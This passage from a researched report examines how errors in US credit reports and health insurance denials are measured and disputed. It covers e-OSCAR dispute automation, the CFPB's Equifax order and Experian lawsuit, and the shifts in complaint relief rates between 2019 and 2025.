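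People may also see the effects of an error without knowing the cause. Victoria Ross, a widow in Virginia, applied for a car loan and found the interest rates unaffordable, which led her to discover that TransUnion was wrongly reporting an unpaid PayPal balance of about $1,200. Ejaz told the committee that Ross filed several disputes, but TransUnion fixed the report only after Consumer Reports intervened. If she had not needed a car, she might never have disputed the error.

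The total number of disputes seems to depend on this kind of accident too. Consumers disputed 47 to 53 million items in 2007, roughly 15 million more than in 2011. The CFPB linked the higher figure to the number of people applying for credit in 2007, particularly for mortgages. The later fall could therefore reflect the collapse of the housing market rather than better credit reports.

Even people who read their credit report may not be able to tell whether it is accurate. The law generally doesn't require anyone to tell borrowers that a lender has sold their debt, except for mortgages, so the report may list a collection agency they have never heard of. Some people will dispute a debt they owe, and others may assume that a stranger's debt is one of their old bills.

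People mostly don't dispute errors that help them. If a credit bureau puts one borrower's unpaid loan in another borrower's file, both reports are wrong, but probably only the second borrower will file a dispute. A future lender could then lose money on the first borrower without learning why. In the FTC's study, where participants were trying to correct their reports, 120 people's scores rose after the changes and only 9 people's fell. These counts don't measure how often errors help borrowers, because participants had little reason to point those errors out.

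For the same reason, dispute rates are a poor way to compare different kinds of account. According to the CFPB, consumers disputed about 1.06% of collection accounts a year but only 0.17% of credit card accounts. This sixfold difference could arise because collection records contain more mistakes, which they may well do, since debts change hands and paperwork gets lost. It could also arise because borrowers have more reason to dispute collection accounts, which all count against them, while many card accounts show years of punctual payments.

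Later CFPB research found disputes far more often on the credit reports of people in majority Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, younger people and people with low credit scores. This complicates the common worry that people with less money or education will not file disputes. CBS News reported that the CFPB had analysed about 5 million credit reports for accounts opened between 2012 and 2019. Borrowers in Black neighbourhoods had disputed 2.8% of car loans and 4.7% of credit card accounts, compared with 0.8% and 2.5% in mostly white neighbourhoods.

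The CFPB did not establish the reason. These borrowers may have had more errors, more negative entries worth challenging, or more contact with credit repair firms. The figures show that disputes are not confined to better-off borrowers, but not that poorer borrowers report most of their errors. If one group has five times as many errors as another and files three times as many disputes, it still leaves a larger share of its errors unreported.

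### Health insurance counts the denials but not the errors

Reporting looks easier to measure in health insurance, because insurers have a record of every denial. KFF, a health policy research nonprofit, analyses the figures that US insurers have to give the government. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans within Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. These plans require prior authorization, meaning the insurer's approval in advance, for some kinds of treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills submitted after treatment, under plans that people buy for themselves through the government website HealthCare.gov.

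| | Share denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 (before treatment) | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 (before treatment) | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Marketplace plans, 2024 (after treatment, in-network) | 19% | under 1% | about 34% |

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, and reversed themselves in four out of five appeals. We can't tell from these appeals how many of all the refusals were wrong, because people appealed only about 11 or 12 out of every 100. Insurers reversed about 9 of those, and nobody reviewed the other 88 refusals. Even if insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all 88 were correct, to about 98%, if none were.

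Two insurers can publish identical appeal figures even if one makes eight times as many mistakes. Suppose each refuses 1,000 requests, receives 115 appeals and reverses 93 refusals. The first wrongly refused 100 requests, and nearly everyone affected appealed. The second wrongly refused 800, but most of those patients were too ill or too discouraged to appeal.

Shavell's model gives a reason to expect a high success rate among appeals, but the number of errors can't be inferred from that rate in these figures. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed only 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment and similar supplies and won 63.9% of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance journeys, they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. The category with fewer appeals had the higher success rate, but this pattern doesn't hold across Medicare Advantage insurers. Kaiser's members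 appealed least often, at 1.6%, and also had the lowest success rate, at 51%, while 95.5% of appeals at Centene succeeded.

The success rate is an imperfect measure of insurer error, even among appealed cases. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. The insurer could then have been right to refuse on the information it had and right to approve later, and the fault might lie in a confusing form. A refusal that survives an appeal may also be wrong, because the insurer is reviewing its own decision. KFF cites a study of four states in which almost half of external reviews, conducted by people outside the insurer, overturned the original denial. People who reach external review are likely to have unusually strong cases, so this rate can't be applied to other denials either.

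Appeals are even rarer in Marketplace plans. Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and people appealed at least 262,982 of them, or roughly three in a thousand. Many of the denials that nobody appealed may have done no harm. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. If a doctor's office files a new claim and gets paid, the old one still counts as denied. But KFF's figures leave out claims that insurers first denied and then paid when someone resubmitted them, so they miss some errors that people got corrected.

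But many people also don't know that they have a right to appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace members knew that they might be able to appeal to someone outside the insurer. Of the members who lost an appeal to their insurer in 2024, about 4% went on to appeal outside it. The KFF survey also found that only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Of these figures, this is the closest to a reporting rate, although people decided for themselves what counted as a problem, and not every problem was an insurer's error.

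None of this shows how often algorithms wrongly deny care. Insurers already process claims with proprietary automated systems that the public knows very little about, and some use AI to review prior authorization requests. The Medicare Advantage figures are totals for each contract and don't break down denials by type of treatment or by the role software played. An 80.7% success rate may therefore reflect algorithmic errors, human errors and incomplete paperwork, in unknown proportions. In January 2026 the government began testing AI in prior authorization for selected services under traditional Medicare in six states, but it has released little information about the technology.

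Insurers have been reporting marketplace denials since 2015, but according to KFF the federal government has not yet used the figures to oversee insurers. In 2026 the agency that runs Medicare began a pilot to collect more detailed figures, covering each Medicare Advantage plan and service, and it expects to extend the pilot to all plans in 2027. An overseer could then see that one insurer keeps refusing the same treatment and losing the appeals, which would be a reason to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

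## How automated dispute handling works and where errors survive it

Credit bureaus process tens of millions of disputed items a year. The CFPB described each step of the process in 2012, and much of its description still holds. A bureau reduces the consumer's explanation to a short code, sends the code to the furnisher and generally adopts the furnisher's answer. This process corrects some kinds of error well but rarely corrects others, depending on where the error began.

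### From a letter to a code

Suppose a man's credit report shows a late card payment in March, but he has a bank statement proving that he paid on time. In 2011 he could dispute the error by writing to the bureau (44% of disputes), using its website (42%) or phoning (13%). Online, he had to pick one or two codes from a list of 29 to describe the error. If he wrote or phoned, a bureau employee picked the codes and occasionally added a short explanation.

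The bureau first applied its own rules to see whether it could settle the dispute alone. If someone disputed a misspelled name or an old address, it might accept the correction. It could also change an entry based on a document it considered authentic, or reject a dispute as frivolous. The bureaus settled about 15% of disputes in these ways in 2011. The CFPB did not know how many of those disputes consumers won, but one bureau reported that it turned away roughly 16% of its disputes because they repeated a recent one that the furnisher had already answered.

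The other 85% went to furnishers through e-OSCAR, which Equifax, Experian, TransUnion and the smaller bureau Innovis built and own. In 2011 it connected them to 16,000 furnishers. The electronic form carried the codes and had room for 255 characters of text, or about two sentences, but only 26% of forms included any text. e-OSCAR could not carry attachments, so the man's bank statement would generally have stayed with the bureau. Industry sources attributed this limit to technical constraints, privacy and the difficulty of telling whether a document was genuine. The bureaus also argued that the codes summarised most disputes fairly.

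An employee at the furnisher typically looked up the account in the company's electronic records and chose one of four responses: confirm the entry as accurate, change it, delete it, or delete it because of fraud. The bureau generally followed the furnisher's response. A furnisher that changed or deleted an entry also had to tell the other bureaus it reported to, so that the consumer would not have to dispute the same error with each one.

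Some disputes suit a code better than others. A furnisher can easily look up a disputed balance. But in a third of e-OSCAR disputes in the last three months of 2011, consumers said the account was not theirs. The account might belong to a namesake or an ex-husband, a thief might have opened it, or the consumer might have forgotten a store card from years ago. Each possibility calls for a different check, and the details the furnisher needs to choose the right one are mostly in the consumer's letter.

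### What has changed since 2012

The industry soon fixed the most obvious gap. According to the FTC, a new version of e-OSCAR forwarded documents people mailed and required lenders to review them before finishing an investigation. By the end of 2013, people could also upload documents online. In *Supervisory Highlights Consumer Reporting Special Edition* (2017), the CFPB wrote that its inspections had led to "significant advances" in accuracy and in the oversight of furnishers.

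The CFPB's later findings about Equifax are much less favourable. Its *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement that Equifax accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes flaws going back to at least October 2017. Equifax was processing about 765,000 disputes a month, or more than nine million a year, whereas all three bureaus together had received about eight million in 2011.

The CFPB called Equifax's exchange with furnishers "almost entirely automated". Equifax summarised each dispute in one or two codes. People who used its website could choose only from ready-made descriptions covering less than a quarter of the codes, and its procedures encouraged employees to use a few generic codes. Extra text was sometimes "cryptic or garbled". The furnisher answered with a two-digit code and any updated account data, but could not explain what it had investigated. In the vast majority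 of disputes, Equifax accepted the answer without review.

Equifax attached people's documents to most of the credit disputes it sent to furnishers, but its own employees never looked at most of the documents that arrived online. The documents it did consider generally had to show the consumer's name, address and full account number, and in some cases the furnisher's letterhead. The bank statement from the man with the late payment would probably fail if it showed only part of the card number. Equifax did not publish these criteria or tell people why a document had failed them. Forwarding documents was therefore a limited improvement, because it left the evidence mainly with the furnisher whose records it contradicted.

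Staffing levels also suggest how little a bureau can investigate for itself. ProPublica reported that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items in 2021, or about 222,000 items per worker. Someone working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would have to handle one item about every 32 seconds.

That figure needs adjusting because one dispute can cover several items. Disputes averaged between four and five items in 2011, which would give each worker a little over two minutes per dispute. Software also handles many items without a worker. If workers dealt only with the 15% of items that bureaus settled internally that year, they would have had about three and a half minutes for each. But giving all 38 million items ten minutes each would have taken roughly 3,200 people. TransUnion says it has since added staff but would not say how many. Furnishers probably did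 whatever proper investigation most of these items received.

Equifax's automation, as the CFPB describes it, consists of codes and fixed business rules. An AI model that can read letters might do parts of this work better. For instance, it could detect that the furnisher's answer contradicts the bank statement and send the case to a person. It could also close disputes more cheaply and with more convincing letters. But the process is weakest at determining whether the bank statement or the furnisher's record is right, and reading the file well does not settle that.

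### What the outcome figures count

The CFPB compiled the results of e-OSCAR disputes that the industry has published for three periods. The 2004 figures appeared in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process*, a report to Congress by the FTC and Federal Reserve Board. The most recent period covers 120 days, which the CFPB dates to 2011 in its table but to 2012 in its text.

| Outcome | 2002 (first nine months) | 2004 (first five months) | 2011 (120 days) |
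|---|---|---|---|
| Modified as the furnisher instructed | 27% | 54% | 61% |
| Verified as reported | 46% | 22% | 22% |
| Deleted at the furnisher's request | 10.5% | 18% | 13% |
| Deleted because the furnisher did not reply | 16% | 6% | 4% |
| Deleted because of fraud | not given | not given | 0.5% |

Furnishers rejected only 22% of disputes in 2011, and most of the rest ended in a modification. On these figures alone, consumers seem to do well, and much better than in 2002.

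But a furnisher can modify a record without making the correction the consumer asked for. Many large furnishers automatically send the latest account information whenever they receive a dispute, whether or not they think the old information was wrong. If in June the man disputes his late payment, the card company might send back June's balance and leave the late mark in place. The industry would still count his dispute as modified.

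The 2011 figures therefore give only a very wide range for the share of disputes that consumers won. Deletions, which are usually what the consumer wants, total 17.5%, but the share would be nearly 79% if every modification also gave the consumer what they asked for. The rise in modifications since 2002 might reflect better investigations, more automatic updating, or both.

The fall in deletions for lack of a reply is also hard to interpret. In 2002, about one dispute in six succeeded because the furnisher did not reply. By 2011, furnishers were replying far more reliably, so fewer disputes succeeded by default. This may have improved accuracy, since some of the earlier deletions would have removed accurate entries, but furnishers' replies can be wrong even when they are prompt.

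The FTC's accuracy study offers a better measure, because it compared each request with the changes that followed. The bureaus modified 55% (864) of the 1,561 disputed items whose outcome the FTC could determine, and 37% of the people who filed disputes got every change they requested. Trained helpers wrote the letters, so ordinary disputes may well succeed less often.

### Why some errors pass the check

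Shelby Roberts complained that her dispute was checked only against the source of the error. Ordinary disputes have the same weakness, because the furnisher's employee usually compares the entry only with the furnisher's own records. Suppose the card company credited the man's March payment to someone else's account. Its records show no payment from him in March, so the employee will confirm the late mark in good faith.

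The bureaus have a reasonable argument for asking the furnisher about a dispute. The furnisher sees the customer's bills and payments, which the bureau never does. The law also requires furnishers to report accurately and investigate disputes, and the bureaus told the CFPB that they rely on furnishers to do so. Consumers can also be wrong, and a bureau that simply believed them would delete many real debts. In its 2015 follow-up, the FTC tried to re-interview 78 people who had said that a lender's account on their report was not theirs. Interviewers reached 51, and 14 of them now recognised the account or thought it might be theirs.

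The furnisher's records are not independently checked at any other stage either. When a furnisher sends its monthly data, the bureaus' software looks for blank fields and contradictions, such as a new balance on a closed account, and it often rejects whole files at first. A false late-payment mark passes because it contradicts nothing else in the file. As of 2012, the bureaus did not ask consumers whether the data was true, or examine how furnishers kept their records.

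The process works best when the furnisher's records are right and the bureau's copy is wrong or out of date. If a borrower has paid off a loan and the lender has recorded the payment, the lender can look up the account and correct the old balance. Errors in names and addresses are also easy to fix, because a bureau can often accept the correction or compare it with other identity records. A debt collector that has lost track of a debt may be unable to verify it, and the bureau then has to delete the entry.

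Errors in the furnisher's own records are much more likely to survive. The CFPB lists payments that a furnisher never posted, payments it assigned to the wrong account, and people it recorded as owing money on a card they were only allowed to use. A loan can also lose part of its payment history when it moves to a company with a different computer system. Debt collection is especially prone to this, because the latest buyer of a debt may not have the original application or a statement showing the last payment. The buyer may then check a disputed entry against little more than the data it bought.

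A mixed file contains another person's account, and the furnisher's records may correctly show that the account exists, what is owed and that the account holder stopped paying. A furnisher that checks only those facts will confirm the entry. To find the error, someone has to compare the identifying details on the account with those on the credit report closely enough to notice that they belong to different people.

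Even that comparison can miss identity theft, because a thief who opens an account uses the victim's real name and Social Security number. The law separately lets a victim who sends proof of identity, an identity theft report and a statement have the bureau block the entry within four business days, without the furnisher's agreement. The CFPB found that between 2017 and 2019 Equifax did not review the police reports and sworn statements that people submitted online with such disputes. Equifax later began reviewing them, but rejected some under requirements it had not disclosed.

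Equifax sent bankruptcy disputes to an outside company that searched public records automatically, and until February 2023 it generally did not include the consumer's documents. Equifax could easily have checked the cases independently on PACER, the federal courts' cheap online service, where anyone with an account can look up a case. But its policies did not provide for employees to use PACER, even when a consumer's court papers contradicted the outside company's answer. This resulted in false information about some people's bankruptcies.

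Missing entries are hard to dispute online, because a dispute begins when the consumer selects an item on the report, and someone whose good history has disappeared has nothing to select. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that the bureaus had refused to restore to his credit report a mortgage he had paid for a decade. Lenders then said he did not have enough years of credit, and he could not refinance his home or car. After ProPublica contacted Wells Fargo, which serviced the mortgage, the bank apologised to him and said it would investigate.

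Finally, a bureau can hold accurate data and still calculate the wrong result from it. On March 17, 2022, Equifax put faulty code into a server that calculated credit scores. For about three weeks, some calculations used a fixed date instead of the current one, which could produce errors about, for example, whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a card. Equifax concluded that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were too low by 25 points or more. Someone who checked every entry on their report during those weeks could have found nothing wrong. Faults in AI systems will often be of this kind, where the mistake is in the calculation and the people affected can see only their own data.

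### Trying again

Someone who loses a dispute can file another, but the second check usually works like the first. Suppose 100 entries are wrong, 60 because the bureau's copy differs from the furnisher's records and 40 because the records themselves are wrong. If the first round of disputes corrects all 60, another round will again confirm the other 40, because the bureau's copy matches the furnisher's records. People with real errors who keep disputing them are therefore especially likely to need independent evidence.

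Equifax's policy was to presume that a third dispute about the same item within 90 days was frivolous unless the consumer added something new. This was a sensible defence against credit repair firms that send the same letter every month, but it depended on the earlier investigations being adequate, and Equifax had no effective way to tell when they weren't. The two-digit answer also gave the consumer little idea what new information might help. According to the CFPB, Equifax had recognised internally that it could not identify people caught in this cycle of repeat disputes, but had not devoted the resources to fix the problem.

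Even people whose disputes succeeded could not always tell that they had. One Equifax letter stated both that the disputed information had been "verified as accurate" and that Equifax had deleted it. The letters did not show the entry before and after the dispute. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax also told about 250,000 people that investigations that had already ended were still in progress.

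A year after its accuracy study, the FTC interviewed 121 of the 179 participants who had disputed at least one item that the bureaus did not change. Of these 121, 37 now fully accepted the bureaus' version, and 84 still believed that at least one item was wrong. Of those 84, 42 planned to give up, 38 had continued disputing or intended to, and 4 were undecided.

Nobody established which of the 84 were right. In 40% of the abandoned disputes, the person considered the error unimportant or was not interested in pursuing it. Lack of time accounted for 23%, little hope of success for 10% and too much effort for 9%. These decisions may be sensible, but the FTC points out that people can't know beforehand how much a correction would change their credit score. Poor communication may also discourage them. Of the 121, 49 said the bureau had never told them the result, and about half of those who remembered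 being told said they had received no explanation. Some may have forgotten or thrown away the letter.

The same study found that corrections usually last. Helpers obtained new reports for 202 of the people whose reports the bureaus had changed, and removed items had reappeared for only two of them. This was the first study to check reports for returning items instead of relying on people's memory. In an earlier government survey, 13% of consumers who had an error removed said it later came back.

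In one of the two cases, deleting a collection debt had raised a man's credit score from 576 to 607. The debt returned with a balance of $817 instead of $487, and his score dropped back to where it had started. He decided not to dispute it again because he considered it a waste of time. In the other case, a telecom account that a woman had successfully disputed came back as a collection debt.

Equifax's rules allowed a deleted item to return to a consumer's file. The company usually hid the item and kept an electronic trace of it, so that its software could recognise the item if a furnisher sent it again. But the software blocked the item only if certain fields matched almost exactly, so a debt could come back when its owner sold it to another collector. Sometimes Equifax deleted the trace as well, leaving nothing to compare. When a consumer complained that a deleted item had returned, the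 company had no code for that problem and treated the dispute as new.

The CFPB doesn't give an overall rate at which corrected errors return, so its findings don't contradict the FTC's 1%. The FTC also followed up for only one year, and many debts may not have changed hands again in that time. Even a low rate can affect many people. If half of Equifax's nine million disputes a year led to a correction and 1% of those corrections were later reversed, about 45,000 errors would return every year.

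### The Equifax order

The order requires Equifax to change most of the practices described above. Its website must offer every dispute code, give examples of useful documents and show people the entry they are disputing. Its letters must show the entry before and after the investigation. Equifax must also keep a complete record of each dispute for three years, including the documents and the furnisher's answer, so that an employee who receives a second dispute can see what happened to the first.

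Several terms of the order address Equifax's reliance on furnishers. Equifax may no longer adopt a furnisher's answer without evaluating it, and must write rules for spotting answers that are illogical or conflict with its own data. It must review earlier disputes about the same item before rejecting a repeat dispute, and check disputed bankruptcies against court records or another public source. It must also try to recognise deleted debts that return under a different collector's name. Finally, it needs measures for identifying furnishers that investigate badly and for deciding when to remove a furnisher's data altogether.

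These terms could make the check much less circular, but most still don't bring in independent evidence. Suppose the card company confirms the man's late payment with a logical answer that fits everything in Equifax's files. Only his bank statement could then expose the mistake, so correcting it depends heavily on whether Equifax's employees take the statement seriously. The requirement to consider such documents may therefore matter more than the new software rules.

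The order also covers changes to Equifax's own software. Besides the scoring error, a coding mistake in March 2022 duplicated disputed collection debts in 46,400 files. Equifax corrected the code in April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. It must now consider how a change to its systems could affect consumers before making it, and monitor the results afterwards.

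Equifax agreed to pay a $15 million penalty, which would be about 23 cents per dispute if it had handled 765,000 disputes every month from October 2017 to January 2025. Private lawsuits have cost it more. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* describes a settlement with people whose scores were affected by the 2022 error. Gendron (2026), in *Do you qualify for a payment*, describes a $30 million settlement with people who had disputed a "hard inquiry", the record left when a lender checks someone's report for a credit application. On the same day as the regulatory action against Equifax, the CFPB ordered a furnisher, Honda's car finance business, to pay $12.8 million for credit reporting violations, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025).

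Equifax had a year to test its new website and letters with consumers and another 120 days to launch the website, which put the deadline in about May 2026. It must then comply for five more years. In June 2026, the CFPB's public case page, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, mentioned no change to the order, but the order may not survive. *Enforcement Actions Derailed Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), a factsheet from the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, counts at least 23 settled cases in which the agency's new leadership has canceled or changed the terms.

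### The lawsuit against Experian

Ten days before the Equifax order, the CFPB sued Experian over very similar practices. The agency's case summary, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, alleges that Experian routinely only forwarded disputes to the furnisher and carried out the answer, even when it had evidence that the furnisher was unreliable, and that it let deleted debts return when a new furnisher reported them. If the allegations are true, two competing bureaus had the same weaknesses, which would point to the shared design of the process as well as to poor management at either company.

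Experian denies the allegations. It called the lawsuit "completely without merit" and told the court that it investigates "every consumer dispute thoroughly", ProPublica reported. It also argued that the CFPB had sued too late and was making an "attempt to legislate through enforcement", according to Law360. In Experian's view, the lawsuit would impose duties that the law does not contain. The law does not specify how far a "reasonable" reinvestigation must go beyond the furnisher's answer, so the case could help settle that question.

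The case has continued under the CFPB's new leadership. In March 2025 Judge Michelle Williams Court refused the agency's request to pause the lawsuit while the new acting director reviewed it. In May she found that the CFPB had adequately alleged that Experian improperly collected information from consumers and failed to send furnishers complete records of disputes, as Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025) reported. She did not decide whether the allegations were true.

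The two sides spent much of the following year disputing whether the CFPB had sued in time. The court found some claims too old, and the CFPB had to amend its complaint twice to show that an agreement with Experian's parent company had extended the time limit. In October 2025 the court let the case proceed. The CFPB then asked it to throw out five of Experian's six defences. Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the court removed only one, the argument that the agency had unreasonably delayed. In July 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and no court had ruled on whether Experian's investigations were reasonable.

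## Whether relief depends on enforcement or on the quality of disputes

By January 2025 the CFPB had sued Experian and settled with Equifax. Its complaint figures are a rough test of whether such enforcement helps consumers. A credit bureau has up to 60 days to give a final answer to a complaint, and it labels the outcome itself. If it doesn't report relief, it usually chooses "closed with explanation", meaning it gave reasons but changed nothing.

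Since 2019, the relief rate has ranged from under 2% to about 50%. If it depends on how closely the regulator is watching rather than on the merits of the complaints, people with good evidence will be denied relief whenever the regulator stops watching.

### The fall of 2020

A complaint is "covered" if it is about inaccurate information and the person says they have already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. The law requires the bureau to review covered complaints and tell the CFPB what it did. The three bureaus reported relief in nearly 25% of these complaints in 2019, but in less than 2% by 2021.

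The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022) traces the fall to a change in the bureaus' replies. Starting around April 2020, about half of covered complaints received a standard reply saying that the bureau suspected a third party, such as a credit repair firm, was involved and would take no further action. Another 30% received one saying that the bureau would handle the complaint as a dispute. Equifax and Experian had previously taken more than three weeks, on average, to close a complaint, but by mid-2020 all three bureaus were closing complaints in under ten days.

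Part of this fall was in reported relief and doesn't necessarily mean the bureaus corrected fewer errors. If Equifax passed a complaint to its dispute department and later deleted the entry, the complaint still counted as closed without relief, and the CFPB never learned of the deletion.

The CFPB found that the new replies came before most of the increase in complaints, so the increase probably wasn't the main cause. Covered complaints about Experian rose from 28,500 in 2019 to 78,400 in 2020, and the other two bureaus saw similar growth. All three bureaus made major changes in April and May 2020, just after the pandemic began. The CFPB had also issued a statement that spring on how it would enforce the Fair Credit Reporting Act during the pandemic, and consumer groups later urged it to revoke the extra time it had allowed for disputes. Looser enforcement may therefore have played a part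 in 2020 too, although the timing alone can't establish that.

Even the 25% rate in 2019 may not have been the natural level. The FTC ran an earlier version of the programme and received reports from the bureaus on more than 17,000 disputed items between 2004 and 2007. The bureaus resolved 10,600 of them, or about 62%, as the consumer asked.

### What the filters caught

The bureaus defended the third-party reply as a filter against credit repair firms. According to one version of the reply, a complaint could fail because its wording resembled that of 20 or more others within 45 days, or because several consumers shared an email address. The CFPB found that its own sample dispute letters, and wording recommended by the FTC, could trigger these filters. Consumers who followed this advice closely therefore risked getting no answer. Even when the CFPB could trace complaints to a unique source,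 Experian gave nearly 44% of them a standard reply.

The similarity rule is especially bad for oversight. If a loan servicer misreports thousands of loans in the same way, the borrowers' complaints will be similar, and even more similar if they copy the same official letter. The rule would discard those complaints because they form a pattern.

A House subcommittee asked the bureaus how they screened disputes that arrived by post, and the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) describes the answers. Experian looked at whether letters had a similar ink colour, font or wording. TransUnion's employee guide mentioned multiple envelopes of the same size, colour and type. The subcommittee considered such criteria broad and speculative. The CFPB thought that a bureau often can't tell who wrote a complaint without contacting the consumer, as other companies typically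 do when they suspect an unauthorised third party is involved.

The bureaus also cited FTC guidance and some court decisions under which a bureau need not investigate a dispute sent by a credit repair firm. The CFPB replied that this rule covers disputes but not complaints, which the law allows a representative to file.

The problem the bureaus described was real, however. Between October 2021 and September 2022, the CFPB received nearly one million credit reporting complaints and sent only about 565,000 of them to companies. It held back most of the rest because it suspected that third parties were hiding their involvement. The CFPB had criticised the bureaus' filters but was also filtering out many complaints itself, though it wrote to the people named in those complaints to explain how they could file again.

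### The recovery of 2022

The CFPB published its criticism in January 2022 and promised to use its powers to get consumers better answers. Individual replies soon became much more common. The agency estimated from weekly data that Experian changed its practice in the last week of December 2021, TransUnion in the first week of January and Equifax in late April. Experian seems to have changed slightly before the report, so if the report was the cause, Experian must have known that criticism was coming. Congress was also asking questions and had held a hearing on the bureaus in May 2021.

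The CFPB used the change to test the filters. If a filter removes mostly baseless complaints, the ones that get past it should succeed more often than complaints in general. The agency compared complaints that received individual replies before and after the change, counting only replies from staff accounts that were active in both periods. Under the strict filters, 14% of these complaints ended in relief, compared with more than 56% after the bureaus relaxed them. At TransUnion, the share rose from just under 19% to just under 80%.

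The CFPB concluded that the filters had removed complaints that would probably have succeeded. That is likely, but the comparison can't isolate the filters' effect. The pressure that made the bureaus relax the filters may also have made their staff more willing to grant relief. In March 2022 the bureaus also announced changes that the CFPB expected to remove most individual medical debts from credit reports, which might have increased deletions in the later period. Some of the "staff" accounts at TransUnion and Equifax also appear to have been software, which a company can quickly reprogram.

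More direct evidence comes from people the filters had already turned away. They filed more than 230,000 further complaints, and nearly 24,000 of these people received relief after the change. Some may have complained about a different entry the second time, but most very likely did not.

The agency also had better evidence from a natural experiment. Its form lets people complain about several companies at once, so the agency could find those who had sent the same description and attachments to all three bureaus on the same day. It examined these complaints for July 2022 and searched the bureaus' letters for words such as "delete" and "update".

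| | Complaints | Relief reported | Letters suggesting a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 8,693 | 53 (0.6%) | 4,415 (51%) |
| Experian | 8,454 | 2,441 (29%) | 2,327 (28%) |
| TransUnion | 8,685 | 3,876 (45%) | 3,614 (42%) |

Equifax reported almost no relief because it closed nearly every complaint "with explanation", whatever it had done. Yet it described changes in its letters more often than the other two credit bureaus did. Ranking the bureaus by relief rate would put Equifax last, even though it may have changed the most reports.

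The gap between Experian's and TransUnion's letters is also large, given that the complaints were the same. An error can appear in one bureau's file and not in another's, which would explain some of the gap, but the bureaus also reached different conclusions about the same entries. One identity theft victim listed seven false accounts and attached an official theft report. TransUnion verified one account, updated two and deleted the others. Experian said one account had been deleted or did not appear, and confirmed the rest. Equifax said it had started an investigation.

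Relief also does not always mean that the consumer got the right correction. Another person asked Equifax to replace an old address and sent an identity card and a utility bill. Equifax reported updating the address, but the consumer said it had removed the correct one and kept the wrong one.

### The three bureaus in 2025

In February 2025 Russell Vought, a White House official, became the CFPB's acting director and ordered the agency to stop nearly all of its work. It froze investigations and dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion over alleged deceptive practices. In July 2024 the agency had also approved an action against TransUnion over the company's handling of disputes, but settlement talks ended soon after the change of administration.

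ProPublica then found that relief had fallen sharply at two bureaus. Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had been fairly steady for several years but began to drop in the summer of 2025, and by October it had fallen by about half. Equifax, which had accepted its consent order days before the inauguration, showed no similar decline. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center concluded that the bureaus make an effort only when a lawsuit or a regulator forces them to.

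The enforcement explanation fits the main events quite well. Relief rose when the CFPB criticised the bureaus in 2022 and fell when the agency withdrew in 2025, except at the one bureau that was under a binding order. The explanation also fits the bureaus' incentives, since lenders pay them and consumers can't leave.

But earlier figures complicate the case that relief depends on enforcement. ProPublica reports that relief rates under the Biden administration rose to about ten times their 2020 level, but the bureaus began sending standard replies that year. The 2022 rate was only about double the rate in 2019, when the first Trump administration was in office. Experian's relief rate also seems to have fallen well before Vought arrived. The company reported relief in nearly half of covered complaints in 2022 and in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024. The two figures don't cover exactly the same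 complaints, but a gap that large suggests a strict regulator was not enough to keep Experian's rate up.

The comparison with Equifax is suggestive at best. It involves only three companies, and several other differences between them could explain the result:

- The order did not specifically mention complaints to the CFPB. It did require Equifax to investigate disputes better, so its relief rate may have held up because its investigations improved, and not because it feared punishment.
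- Equifax may simply have labelled its outcomes differently. Its reported rate was close to zero in 2022, when about half of its letters described changes, so its later rates must partly reflect a new way of filling in the form.
- Experian was also facing enforcement. The CFPB's lawsuit over its disputes stayed alive throughout 2025, and yet its rate fell furthest. Perhaps a company that has promised to reform behaves differently from one that is still denying the charges in court.

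TransUnion attributes the decline to a change in how it handles complaints from third parties. It told ProPublica that it now sends those without enough documentation to "a more appropriate" internal channel. This resembles what it did in 2020 and has the same effect on the figures, because any correction made in that channel would not appear as relief. The weaker regulator may also have contributed, by making TransUnion feel free to make the change without much risk of objection. Experian told ProPublica that it investigates "all legitimate" complaints, but did not answer specific questions about the decline.

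### Thirty times as many complaints

The credit bureaus blame the fall in the relief rate on the growth in credit reporting complaints, from about 150,000 in 2019 to over five million in 2025. If most of the added complaints are baseless, the relief rate should fall even if the bureaus treat valid complaints the same as before.

Baseless complaints could in principle account for a fall in the relief rate as large as TransUnion's. The National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) gives a total of 5.6 million complaints in 2025, while Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026) gives 6.6 million. Most were about credit reporting, and both sources agree that the total roughly doubled in a year. If a bureau granted relief in 20 of 100 complaints in 2024, and in 20 of 200 in 2025 because the additional 100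 were all baseless, its relief rate would halve from 20% to 10%.

Weaker new complaints can't account for the fall in Experian's relief rate from 20% to under 1%. A bureau that granted relief in 20 of 100 complaints in 2024 would have needed more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 for dilution alone to lower its rate that much. If it received only 200, it granted relief in fewer than two. Unless complaints about Experian grew far faster than complaints in general, Experian must have reported giving relief to far fewer people, whatever the quality of the new complaints.

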